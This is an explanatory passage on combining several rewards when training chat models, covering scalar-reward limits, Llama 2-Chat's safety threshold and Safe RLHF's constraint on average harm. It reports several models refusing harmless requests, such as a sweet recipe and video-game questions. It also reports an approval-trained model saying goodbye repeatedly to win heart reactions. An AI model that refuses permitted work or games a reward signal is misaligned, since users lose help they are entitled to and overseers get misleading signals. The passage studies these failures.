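The rule has its own drawback, because it compares a level of usefulness directly with a level of privacy. Adding five points to every privacy score would change nothing about the replies, but it would switch the rule's result to opening the accounts. A weighted sum would still rank the replies in the same order.

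Someone who prefers weighted sums can also argue that an assistant choosing between the two extreme replies by coin toss would average 5 on both scores, which beats the compromise on both. This is a good defence if only averages matter, but a better average does not undo the harm to the friend whose accounts the user opened.

### Tasks that no scalar reward expresses

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rules that rank policies (complete ways of behaving) by their average scores on several objectives. They prove that a single reward can produce the same ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of those scores. Except in trivial cases, this rules out maximizing the lowest average, or maximizing one average subject to a minimum on another.

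An assistant that always opens the accounts has a lowest average of 0, and so does one that always declines. An assistant that tosses a coin to choose between the two has a lowest average of 5, so the rule ranks it above both. No single reward can reproduce this ranking, because the coin-tosser would earn the average of what the other two earn, so if those two tie, all three tie. For example, scoring each reply by the lower of its two scores gives the coin-tosser 0.

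This result depends on a demanding definition of a task as a ranking of every policy. Skalse and Abate show that if a designer wants only one particular policy that is fixed and never randomizes, there is always a reward that makes it optimal. They prefer the demanding definition because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* uses the same kinds of task to argue against the hypothesis.

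Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found limits even with a single objective. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation and action, not on what came before. One of their tasks is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No Markov reward makes all policies that do this optimal without making others optimal too. They devised an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task or reports that none exists. They tried it on random tasks in small environments, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward.

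The same difficulty affects fairness between users. Suppose two people ask an assistant the same borderline question, and the developer would accept helping both or refusing both, but not helping only one. If the reward scores each conversation separately and both acceptable policies are optimal, then helping and refusing must get the same reward in each conversation, so helping only one person is also optimal. A vector reward can express this task if both people ask equally often. The first score is +1 for helping the first person and −1 for helping the second, and the second score is the reverse. The developer accepts any policy for which neither average score is negative.

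### Five axioms for a reward

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out to specify exactly when the reward hypothesis is true. They describe a goal as preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a single number can represent the value of each history. The reward for a step can then be the change in that number, but computing it may require remembering the whole history.

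A fifth axiom removes the need for memory. It says that if the same event t comes before two different histories, the difference in value between them shrinks by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on the event. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward r represents them, with

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The value of an event followed by a history is the reward for the event plus the discounted value of the history. The task with two users violates the fifth axiom if the users arrive one after the other, because whether the assistant should help the second depends on what it did for the first. In practice, a reward model can solve this problem by reading both conversations together and scoring them for consistency. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model already reads the whole prompt and response, so limits on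 memory matter little within a single conversation.

Limits that come from the other four axioms are harder to remove. The rule that favours the coin-tosser violates Independence, which requires a mix of two equally good options to be equally good. Bowling and colleagues credit *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) with showing that vector rewards can express strictly more tasks than scalar ones, but point out that expressing the additional tasks requires violating at least one axiom.

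### Whether preferences should satisfy the axioms

A proof that a number can represent certain preferences does not show that anyone ought to have those preferences. The theorem applies only to preferences that satisfy its axioms, and Bowling and colleagues write that it presumes "all goals and purposes can be rationally expressed". Someone who finds two replies incomparable violates the Completeness axiom, so the theorem does not apply to them and cannot show that their preferences are mistaken.

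A scalar reward can also represent bad behaviour, so the existence of a reward that makes a behaviour optimal is not evidence that the behaviour is good. For example, if an assistant reveals private information whenever someone asks, a reward of 1 for doing what this assistant does and 0 for anything else makes its behaviour optimal.

The axioms therefore need arguments of their own, such as the case of the musician who accepts two permissible switches and ends up with a worse career. Independence is also open to dispute. A doctor with one dose of medicine and two equally sick patients may think it better to toss a coin than to give the dose to either patient outright, even though neither outcome is better than the other. Independence rules out this preference. A defender can reply that receiving the dose after a fair toss is a different outcome from receiving it through favouritism. That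 answers this counterexample, but if defenders redescribe the outcomes in response to every counterexample, the axiom no longer excludes much.

The impossibility results do not settle the dispute either, because they show which goals a scalar reward excludes but not whether those goals are reasonable. Someone who thinks rational preferences must satisfy Independence can accept everything Skalse and Abate prove and conclude that maximizing the lowest average is a bad rule.

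### Choosing weights before or after training

A developer who wants to combine separate scores can fix the weights before training or choose them later. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) proves that fixing them first can lead to worse results if priorities change. When the KL penalty is weak (a small β), the trained model gives nearly all the probability to whichever response is best under the training weights. If different weights later favour a different response, the model does worse than a system whose weights were chosen at that point.

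The three replies about the silent friend show how large the loss can be. Suppose the original model gives each reply a third of the time, and the developer weights usefulness at 0.7 and privacy at 0.3 and sets β to 1. The replies then receive rewards of 7, 4 and 3. Ideal training produces a model that opens the accounts about 94% of the time, suggests an acquaintance 5% of the time and declines 2% of the time, after rounding.

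The developer then decides that privacy deserves the weight of 0.7. Under the new weights the replies score 3, 4 and 7, and the trained model averages 3.1. The untrained model would have averaged 4.7, and a system that chose its reply after the change would have scored 7. The developer could still sample many replies from the trained model and keep the best, but it would take 58 samples on average to get one that declines, compared with three from the untrained model.

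Gans compares training with an idealized alternative that uses the final weights to pick the best of all possible responses. Real systems can draw only a limited number of samples, and Gans accepts that building the weights in during training is better when priorities are stable or sampling takes too much compute. The theorem also addresses only when the values are weighted. The later choice still uses a weighted sum, so it would never select the compromise.

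Some methods avoid fixing the weights in advance. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents PAMA, which trains one language model against several reward models at once. Earlier methods compared how each reward would change every parameter of the model. He and Maghsudi estimate that, with 10 rewards and 10 billion parameters, this takes about 10¹² operations each time the method combines the rewards. PAMA replaces the comparison with a formula that takes about 10 operations. They tested it on models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters, and the largest ran on a single graphics card. When they trained the smallest model on film reviews, with one reward for positive sentiment and another for length, PAMA did better on both than a fixed weighted sum.

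PAMA still merges the rewards. It measures how far an output exceeds expectations on each reward, counts any shortfall as zero, and uses the smallest result. An output that is longer than expected but no more positive is therefore not reinforced. This resembles maximizing the lower score. He and Maghsudi prove that training converges to a point where no small change to the model would improve every reward. Many such points can exist, and the developer does not choose which one training reaches.

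In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead train a set of policies and let people choose among them. They learn a separate reward model from each of several teachers, then train many policies that weight the teachers differently. They tested the method on simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and closing a drawer, so whether it would work for a chat assistant is an open question. Each policy maximizes a weighted sum, so the set would also lack a compromise like the (4, 4) reply.

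### The postponement objection

One objection to vector rewards is that they only postpone combining the scores, because the assistant must still give the user one reply. The assistant could choose that reply by weighting the scores, which brings back an exchange rate between values at a later stage. It could pick arbitrarily from the Pareto front, and sometimes expose a person's private affairs by chance. Or it could ask a human, who would have to compare the values instead.

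Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. Sharing livers over longer distances gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but it also raises costs and the risk of damage to the organ. The researchers identified the policies on the Pareto front and deliberately left the choice among them to policymakers. One candidate ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance, so if policymakers adopt it, a single number will determine every later decision.

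Wang also argues that the front gives whoever makes the choice less information than it seems to. Two options on the front may be incomparable or equally good, or one may be clearly better. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. If enjoying cake is one of the objectives, both options are on the front, because neither is better on every objective.

The small-improvement test does not help here, because a slightly better cake still does not dominate preventing the Holocaust. On the Pareto front, every pair of options that involves a trade-off shows the pattern of a hard choice, even when nobody finds the choice hard. A system that treated every such pair as incomparable would report hard choices far too often.

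The best reply to the postponement objection is that, although something has to merge the scores, it matters who does it and whether others can see how. Ordinary RLHF data omit the raters' reasons, so a user who dislikes the result has nothing specific to dispute. With the liver policies, by contrast, a patients' group could argue that the penalty for distance is too high.

Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which a system prepares policies for many weightings of its objectives, a person or another system selects one, and overseers review the results and adjust the weights. They imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose software has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the software keeps its objectives separate and tracks its uncertainty about how to trade them off, it can detect the conflict and call a person or shut down safely. If the parrot flies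 straight into the machinery, the software has to act at once, but people can later see which trade-off it made and change it.

Much of this benefit comes from keeping the separate scores, which a developer could record even while training on a weighted sum. It also depends on people using the scores well. Gans cites a study in which radiologists often overrode confident, well-calibrated AI predictions with less accurate judgments of their own. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow. A chat assistant answers too many people for anyone to choose each reply from a set of options, so its developer has to set a rule in advance, such as a minimum safety score, though critics can at least dispute a rule that is written down.

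## Llama 2-Chat: two reward models joined by a threshold

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of open chat models trained against two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It was an early large system to split the reward in this way. Meta has since replaced both the models and the method, but the system is still worth studying because *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact rule for combining the two scores. The rule uses only one of the scores for each reply, with no weighting.

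### Two sets of judgments

Touvron and colleagues used two reward models because they thought a single model would struggle to learn which reply is better while also recognizing prompts that try to elicit something harmful, where a fuller answer may be worse. Using two also let Meta give raters separate instructions for each value. Raters wrote a prompt, chose the better of two replies, and rated how strongly they preferred it on a four-level scale. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons.

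The strength ratings record how far apart two replies are, which ordinary comparisons leave out. To use them, Meta added a margin m to the usual loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big).$$

A strong preference gets a large margin m, which pushes the two scores further apart. Accuracy on helpfulness rose only slightly, from 62.5% to about 63%. The lowest level of the scale, "negligibly better/ unsure", covers both replies that are nearly equal and cases where the rater is in doubt, so a rater who found two replies incomparable could not record that.

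In the safety data, raters also marked whether the replies were safe. Meta left out every pair in which a rater had chosen an unsafe reply over a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer reply. This gave safety priority in the data before any rule combined the two models' scores.

The safety labels also make a threshold possible. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so they cannot support a threshold on their own. Meta therefore added a second term to the loss that uses the labels to train the safety model to tell safe replies from unsafe ones. With this term, the share of unsafe replies that scored below 0.5 rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

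Meta then tested each model on both kinds of comparison. The "clear" pairs are those that raters marked "significantly better".

| Reward model | Safety test, all pairs | Safety test, clear pairs | Helpfulness test, all pairs | Helpfulness test, clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% | 94.3% | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% | 89.9% | 63.2% | 80.7% |

Each model did better on its own subject, but the helpfulness model judged safety almost as well as the safety model. This is probably in part because Meta trained the helpfulness model partly on safety comparisons, so its score reflects some safety. The results don't show that the split was necessary, because they include no single model trained on all the same data.

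### The rule

Both models give scores between 0 and 1. For a prompt x and a reply y, with R_s as the safety score and R_h as the helpfulness score, the combined score is

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged as risky or } R_s(x,y)<0.15\\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Meta tagged the training prompts that might draw an unsafe reply. On the safety test set, the threshold of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. For every 1,000 unsafe replies, it would miss 450 and wrongly flag about 68 safe ones. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe replies but flag more safe ones, so the choice of 0.15 is a judgment about how to balance the two kinds of error.

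If the safety model scores an unsafe reply above the threshold, the error matters little on a tagged prompt, where the safety score is used anyway. On an untagged prompt, the reply receives its helpfulness score instead. Touvron and colleagues give the example of a reply explaining how to set up a Ponzi scheme, which they class as unsafe. It scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness, so its combined score would be 0.98 if the prompt were untagged.

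Meta then replaced the combined score R with its log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), which stretches differences near 0 and 1. Next it whitened the result, which ordinarily means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Meta used whitening to keep training stable and to balance the reward against the KL penalty.

Three replies printed by Touvron and colleagues show how the rule works. They respond to a request for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. The first insults somebody's mother, the second makes fun of wrinkles and adds a reminder not to hurt anyone, and the third objects to the request before offering some gentle jokes. The log-odds are in brackets.

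| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score, untagged | Combined score, tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 (−2.94) | 0.05 (−2.94) |
| Wrinkles | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.66 (0.66) | 0.18 (−1.52) |
| Gentle jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.48 (−0.08) | 0.91 (2.31) |

The tag reverses the order of the last two replies, so whoever decides which prompts are risky has as much influence over the outcome as whoever sets the threshold.

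### Trade-offs on either side of the line

Helpfulness cannot compensate for a safety score below 0.15. If the joke about the mother scored 0.99 for helpfulness, its combined score would still be 0.05. On an untagged prompt, raising the safety score further above 0.15 does not change the combined score. The gentle jokes would still get 0.48 if their safety score fell from 0.91 to 0.16. But a tiny increase in safety that crosses the threshold raises the combined score of a reply with a helpfulness score of 0.66 from just under 0.15 to 0.66.

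The rule can rank a harmful reply above a harmless one, so it doesn't quite give safety strict priority up to a minimum standard. Suppose a harmful reply to an untagged prompt scores 0.14 for safety, and a harmless but useless reply scores 0.95 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness. The rule gives the harmful reply 0.14 and the harmless one 0.07. Helpfulness scores this low do occur, as in a needless refusal printed by Touvron and colleagues that scored 0.04. The rule compares a safety score with a helpfulness score as though 0.1 meant the same on both scales, but nothing in the training of the two models guarantees this.

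Helpfulness can also compensate for harm across replies, because reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward. On the untagged version of the roast prompt, a model that always tells the gentle jokes averages −0.08. A model that jokes about wrinkles 80% of the time and about the mother 20% of the time averages slightly more, −0.06. Ignoring the KL penalty, training would push toward the second model, although a fifth of its replies fall below the threshold. The combined reward therefore satisfies Continuity, and a developer who wants to limit how often harm occurs needs another method, such as the constraint on average harm in Safe RLHF.

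Whitening shifts and stretches all the scores alike, so it does not change this comparison. It does affect how strongly each value shapes the model, because the rule merges the scores before whitening them, so safety and helpfulness share one average and one spread. If more extreme safety scores doubled the spread, every difference in helpfulness would count for half as much against the KL penalty.

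### What the split preserved

Meta kept separate data, models and tests for helpfulness and safety. A developer who found the safety score too lax could retrain the safety model without collecting new judgments of helpfulness. Meta also used the safety score on its own. It sometimes added a cautious instruction to the prompt to get a safer reply, and trained on the new reply only when the safety model scored it above the original.

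However, each reply had only one number by the time reinforcement learning adjusted the chat model. The rule produces many ties, but none of them means that the replies are incomparable. Two replies to an untagged prompt are tied if both score 0.66 for helpfulness, even if one scores 0.18 for safety and the other 0.91. Any gain in helpfulness for one of the replies would break the tie.

Each score also merges several concerns. Meta's safety categories include terrorism, self-harm and unqualified financial advice, and one threshold covers them all. A developer could not tighten the standard for self-harm alone by moving that threshold.

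### Refusals of harmless requests

Touvron and colleagues trained six versions of the model with increasing amounts of safety data and the same amount of helpfulness data. The average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level, but the versions with more safety data refused more harmless requests. The rate of such refusals stayed at or below 0.05% on ordinary prompts, but rose from 15% to 27% on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous. In one case, the model refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, on the grounds that crack is an illegal drug.

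In independent tests, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found the same fault using *XSTest*, a set of 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. The largest Llama 2-Chat model fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%, while GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Much of the problem came from the system prompt, the standing instructions that Meta supplied with the model. Without it, full refusals fell to 14% and partial ones to 15.6%. Meta withdrew the prompt after this and other criticism.

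Röttger and colleagues attribute the remaining refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. The threshold rule may have contributed, because a needless refusal on a tagged prompt is not penalized for being unhelpful. When asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like, the version with the most safety data warned against sexual activity with a pan, scoring 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness. The version with no safety data wrongly described a spicy Thai dish and scored 0.53 and 0.18. The rule would score the warning higher if the prompt were tagged, and the wrong description higher if it were not. Neither team isolated the rule's effect, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

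A later OpenAI method, used in GPT-5, multiplies helpfulness by safety, so both scores affect the reward for every reply (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). For the roast replies, the products are 0.03, 0.12 and 0.44, so the gentle jokes score highest without a tag. A refusal can also get a good helpfulness score by offering useful alternatives. Unlike Meta's rule, the product lets helpfulness make up for lower safety, unless the safety score is zero. For example, a reply that is half as safe but twice as helpful gets the same reward.

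### What Meta did next

Meta dropped the two-model design in Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one reward model "covering different capabilities", trained without the margin, and says that Meta replaced the earlier reinforcement learning algorithm with DPO. Refusals of harmless requests seem to have become less common. In *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), Llama 3.3 refused 5.4% of 340 safe prompts, but it also failed to refuse about one in six unsafe ones. The prompts differ from those in XSTest, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

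In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) experimented with Meta's public chatbot, adding a third reward model to the separate ones for helpfulness and safety. The new model predicts whether a user will respond to a message with a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Users do this for only about 0.1% of messages, so the team built a training set of a million examples, 10% of which had received a heart.

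The team gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for user approval. These weights determined how much each task counted in training and were not used to compute a weighted sum for each reply. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the safety model scored replies to adversarial prompts and the approval model scored replies to prompts from real users. The tasks are therefore combined in the chat model itself, which has to learn from all three at once.

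In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Approval weight 0 | Approval weight 0.1 | Approval weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

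The 28% increase is well established, but the smaller one is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%. Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but those percentages mean little because the score has no natural zero. Still, it is clear enough that helpfulness fell, which shows that fixing a value's weight does not protect it. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 throughout, but its share of the total weight fell from 70% to 54% when the team added approval with a weight of 0.3.

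The most visible side effect was frequent goodbyes. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The version with the highest approval weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained for approval also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The separate approval score was useful outside training, because its average closely tracked changes in heart reactions across ten earlier models (a correlation of 0.95). But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues recommend using it only alongside other checks before a release.

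The experiment used a variant of a framework that *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) describes as maximizing a reward subject to constraints on the model's outputs. Han and colleagues used weights to balance the three values, but suggest it would be better to reward approval only when the helpfulness score is high, as some 2026 methods do with other pairs of rewards. A goodbye in the middle of a conversation would then earn nothing, however many hearts it might attract. This would bring back a threshold much like the one in Llama 2-Chat, but with helpfulness as the value that must reach a minimum.

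## Safe RLHF: a constraint on harm and the price it sets

Llama 2-Chat's threshold rule scores one reply at a time and does not limit how much harm the model does overall. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, proposes training a chat model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm below a level the developer chooses. Training determines how much helpfulness the model gives up to meet that limit.

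### Separate labels and separate models

Workers first labelled each response as safe or harmful. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which include privacy violations, self-harm and financial crime. The workers then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they never had to decide which mattered more. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness and below it for harmlessness.

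Workers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference, as one would expect if people weigh the two values differently. The gap is modest, though, and Dai and colleagues wrote special guides after learning that workers might struggle to judge the two values separately.

The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings in the usual way, and a cost model on the harmlessness data. The cost model gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Its loss includes an extra term for each labelled response, where s is +1 if the response is harmful and −1 if it is safe:

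$$-\log\sigma\big(s\cdot C(x,y)\big).$$

This pushes the cost of harmful responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it, so zero is the boundary between them. The limit on cost depends on these harmful and safe labels, as Meta's threshold did.

### A limit on average cost

A Markov decision process describes a reinforcement learning task by listing the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take, how each action changes the situation, and the reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs and limits the expected total of each. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within every limit. For a chat model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward and cost arrive when the response is complete.

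Dai and colleagues first state their goal as a cost of zero or less for every response to every prompt. Reinforcement learning offers no easy way to guarantee that, so they limit the average instead. With R for the reward model's score, C for the cost and b for the limit, the problem becomes

$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le b.$$

They set b to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the next two. To solve the problem they use the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable multiplier λ that cannot be negative:

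$$L(\theta,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]-b\big).$$

Training adjusts the chat model's parameters θ to raise L, and adjusts λ to lower it. When the average cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive and a larger λ lowers L, so λ rises. When the average cost is below the limit, λ falls. The update rule is

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k\exp\!\big(\alpha\,\lambda_k(\bar C_k-b)\big),$$

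where C̄ is a moving average of recent costs and α sets the speed of adjustment. With λ at 1 and α at 0.04, the value in the later rounds, an average cost five points above the limit raises λ to 1.22 in one step. An average five points below the limit lowers it to 0.82.

### The multiplier as an exchange rate

The limit b is the same for every response, so it has no effect on which responses an update favours. At each update the chat model is therefore trained on a single score:

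$$R(x,y)-\lambda\,C(x,y).$$

A response whose cost is one point higher than another's needs λ more points of reward to get the same score. In practice, Dai and colleagues divide the score by 1 + λ so the weights on helpfulness and harm add up to one. At λ = 1 each value gets half the weight, and at λ = 4 harm gets 80%. Safe RLHF therefore trains on a weighted sum whose weights change during training. Like any single score, this sum cannot represent two responses as incomparable.

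Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that for any fixed λ, the ideal model is the one that maximizes the single reward R − λC under the usual KL penalty. They call the best λ a "shadow price for harmfulness". A shadow price is how much the best achievable result would improve if a limit were loosened by one unit. Raising λ never raises the average cost, and whenever the best λ is above zero, the average cost equals the limit. If a model trained on helpfulness alone would already meet the limit, the shadow price is zero.

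This does not contradict Skalse and Abate's proof that a single reward cannot replace a constraint, because their result concerns the ranking of all policies. The score R − λC identifies the best policy, but it can rank a policy that exceeds the limit above one that stays within it.

Similarly, governments that cap pollution and let companies trade permits choose the cap, and the market sets the price. A cap has a practical advantage over a fixed weight. If a new reward model gave scores twice as far apart, a fixed weight on cost would count for half as much. With a cap, the multiplier would rise to compensate, and the limit would stay the same.

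A limit may also be easier to defend in public than an exchange rate between helpfulness and harm. However, no one can tell from an average cost of −3 on the cost model's scale how many responses are harmful or how harmful they are. Training to meet the limit also sets an exchange rate, λ, which no one has to approve. If harmful requests became more common, λ could rise sharply and the model could start refusing borderline requests that it used to answer, without any decision by the developer.

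### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model that gave harmful answers to about half of their evaluation prompts. In each of three rounds they collected new responses, had workers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained training. Before the second and third rounds, researchers searched for prompts that made the current model give harmful answers and added them to the prompt set.

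Workers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model. Human evaluators also compared the models' answers, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The final model rated 364 points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to beating Alpaca about 89% and 80% of the time.

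The extra data and the attack prompts probably account for part of this improvement. A comparison with fixed weights is better evidence of the constraint's effect. The team trained models on R − νC with seven weights ν from 0.01 to 100, and GPT-4 judged the answers. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but fell short of Safe RLHF.

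In theory, a fixed weight equal to the best multiplier would produce the same ideal model. Safe RLHF's advantage must then come from finding a weight that the seven trials missed, or from changing the weight during imperfect training. Both are useful, but neither removes the exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness from the finished model.

### The averaging problem

Suppose 90% of a model's responses have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of +9. The average is

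$$0.9\times(-1)+0.1\times 9=0.$$

The model meets a limit of 0 on average cost, but one response in ten is seriously harmful. A model whose responses all had a cost of +0.1 would break the limit, even though none of them is far above 0. If the cost of the first model's harmless responses fell from −1 to −2, the cost of its harmful ones could double to +18 and the average would still be 0. A stricter limit does not prevent this, since a model with 90% of its responses at −5 and 10% at +15 meets a limit of −3.

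Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. It is especially hard to justify given how the cost model is trained. The extra term in its loss trains the score to approximate the log-odds that a response is harmful, so a cost of −1 corresponds to a 27% chance of harm, and −10 to about 0.005%. A drop from −1 to −10 may only reflect greater confidence that a pancake recipe is harmless, yet it can offset the cost of instructions that hurt someone.

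Peng and colleagues measured how much the average hides. They compared Safe RLHF with their own method, RePO, on two starting models.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Responses with cost of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Instruction examples only | 7.51 | 41.6% |
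| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% |

The second Safe RLHF model has an average harm score well below zero, but almost a quarter of its responses fall on the harmful side of zero. Another test started with a model that met the limit on average even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint made it no safer. This fits the theory, since the penalty on harm falls toward zero once the average is within the limit.

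### Harms to separate people

An average is a sensible target for some harms. A company that wants its model to write less spam can reasonably let a good week make up for a bad one.

Privacy is different because it belongs to each person separately. Suppose ten worried users ask an assistant about ten friends who have gone silent. The assistant protects nine of the friends but helps the tenth user break into the friend's account. Protecting the nine even more carefully does nothing for the tenth, who still has a complaint. Yet the average lets extra protection for the nine offset the harm to the tenth.

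A defender of averages can reply that no useful assistant can promise never to harm anyone. If mistakes fall at random, everyone faces the same small risk, and most people may gain more from the assistant than they lose. This is a fair point about users, who get the benefits as well as the risk, but it is less convincing for the friend, who may never use the assistant. It also fails if mistakes are not random, for example if the assistant usually protects people but regularly exposes those whose ex-partners ask about them.

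Safe RLHF uses one cost for all 14 categories of harm, so fewer privacy violations can offset more advice on self-harm. A constrained Markov decision process allows several costs, so a developer could instead set a separate limit for each kind of harm, each with its own multiplier. This would prevent that offsetting, but a privacy limit would still apply to an average over many people. With lexicographic priority for safety, no gain in helpfulness could offset more harm, and a penalty scaled to rights violations would single out the gravest harms. Either approach could still rely on an average.

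### Repairs that keep the average

Several later methods make Safe RLHF more reliable or flexible without changing the quantity it limits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses the risk that the average cost on a sample of prompts may be lower than the true average. Its method, HC-RLHF, holds back some prompts for a final test and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the average cost. It returns the trained model only if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found". That report reflects doubt about whether the model meets the limit, not a judgment that two values are incomparable.

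With a permitted error rate of 10%, none of 30 runs returned a model that broke the limit. A method that failed 10% of the time would have only about a 4% chance of getting through 30 runs without a failure. The guarantee assumes that future users send the same kinds of prompts. HC-RLHF also trains its cost model on comparisons without the safety labels, so a cost of zero may not separate safe responses from harmful ones.

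HC-RLHF still lets low costs on some responses offset high costs on others. With 4,000 test responses, a model with costs of −1.1 on 90% of them and +9 on the other 10% would have an average cost of −0.09 and an upper bound of about −0.03, so it would pass a limit of 0.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit, so the developer chooses both the limit and the size of the penalty. The paper proves that a large enough penalty keeps any excess over the limit small, and states that the method enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". Harmless responses can still offset harmful ones in the average, but less than before, because cost scores run from 0 to 1 and a harmless response can no longer earn a large credit such as −10. If harmful responses score 1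 and harmless ones 0, the average is the share of responses that are harmful, so a limit of 0.1 still permits one in ten.

They also found serious errors in Safe RLHF's cost model. Out of 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF, the cost model marked 94 as safe, whereas human experts judged at least 714 safe. It scored ordinary suggestions for "killing time at the airport" as unsafe. By inflating costs, such errors also raise the multiplier and encourage needless refusals.

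The inference-time method of Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues leaves the chat model unchanged. It finds λ on a small set of prompts, then samples several responses to each new prompt and picks the one with the highest R − λC. A developer can change the limit without retraining, so a change in priorities after training doesn't cause the loss that Gans identified. As before, the limit applies to the average across prompts, so safe responses can offset harmful ones.

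### Repairs that look beyond the average

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new model's whole distribution of costs with a reference model's. They sort each model's costs from lowest to highest and compare them rank by rank. Ideally, the new model's cost would be no higher at any rank, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. This would rule out making the worst tenth of responses worse in exchange for improving the rest.

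The training rule is weaker than the ideal. It averages the improvements over all ranks, counting any rank that got worse as zero, and requires the average to be at least 10. Suppose the reference model has 90% of its costs at −1 and 10% at +9. A new model with 90% at −13 and 10% at +20 improves by 12 points at 90% of the ranks, which gives an average of 10.8 and satisfies the rule. The team reports that the number of worsened ranks typically falls toward zero by the end of training, but the rule does not require this.

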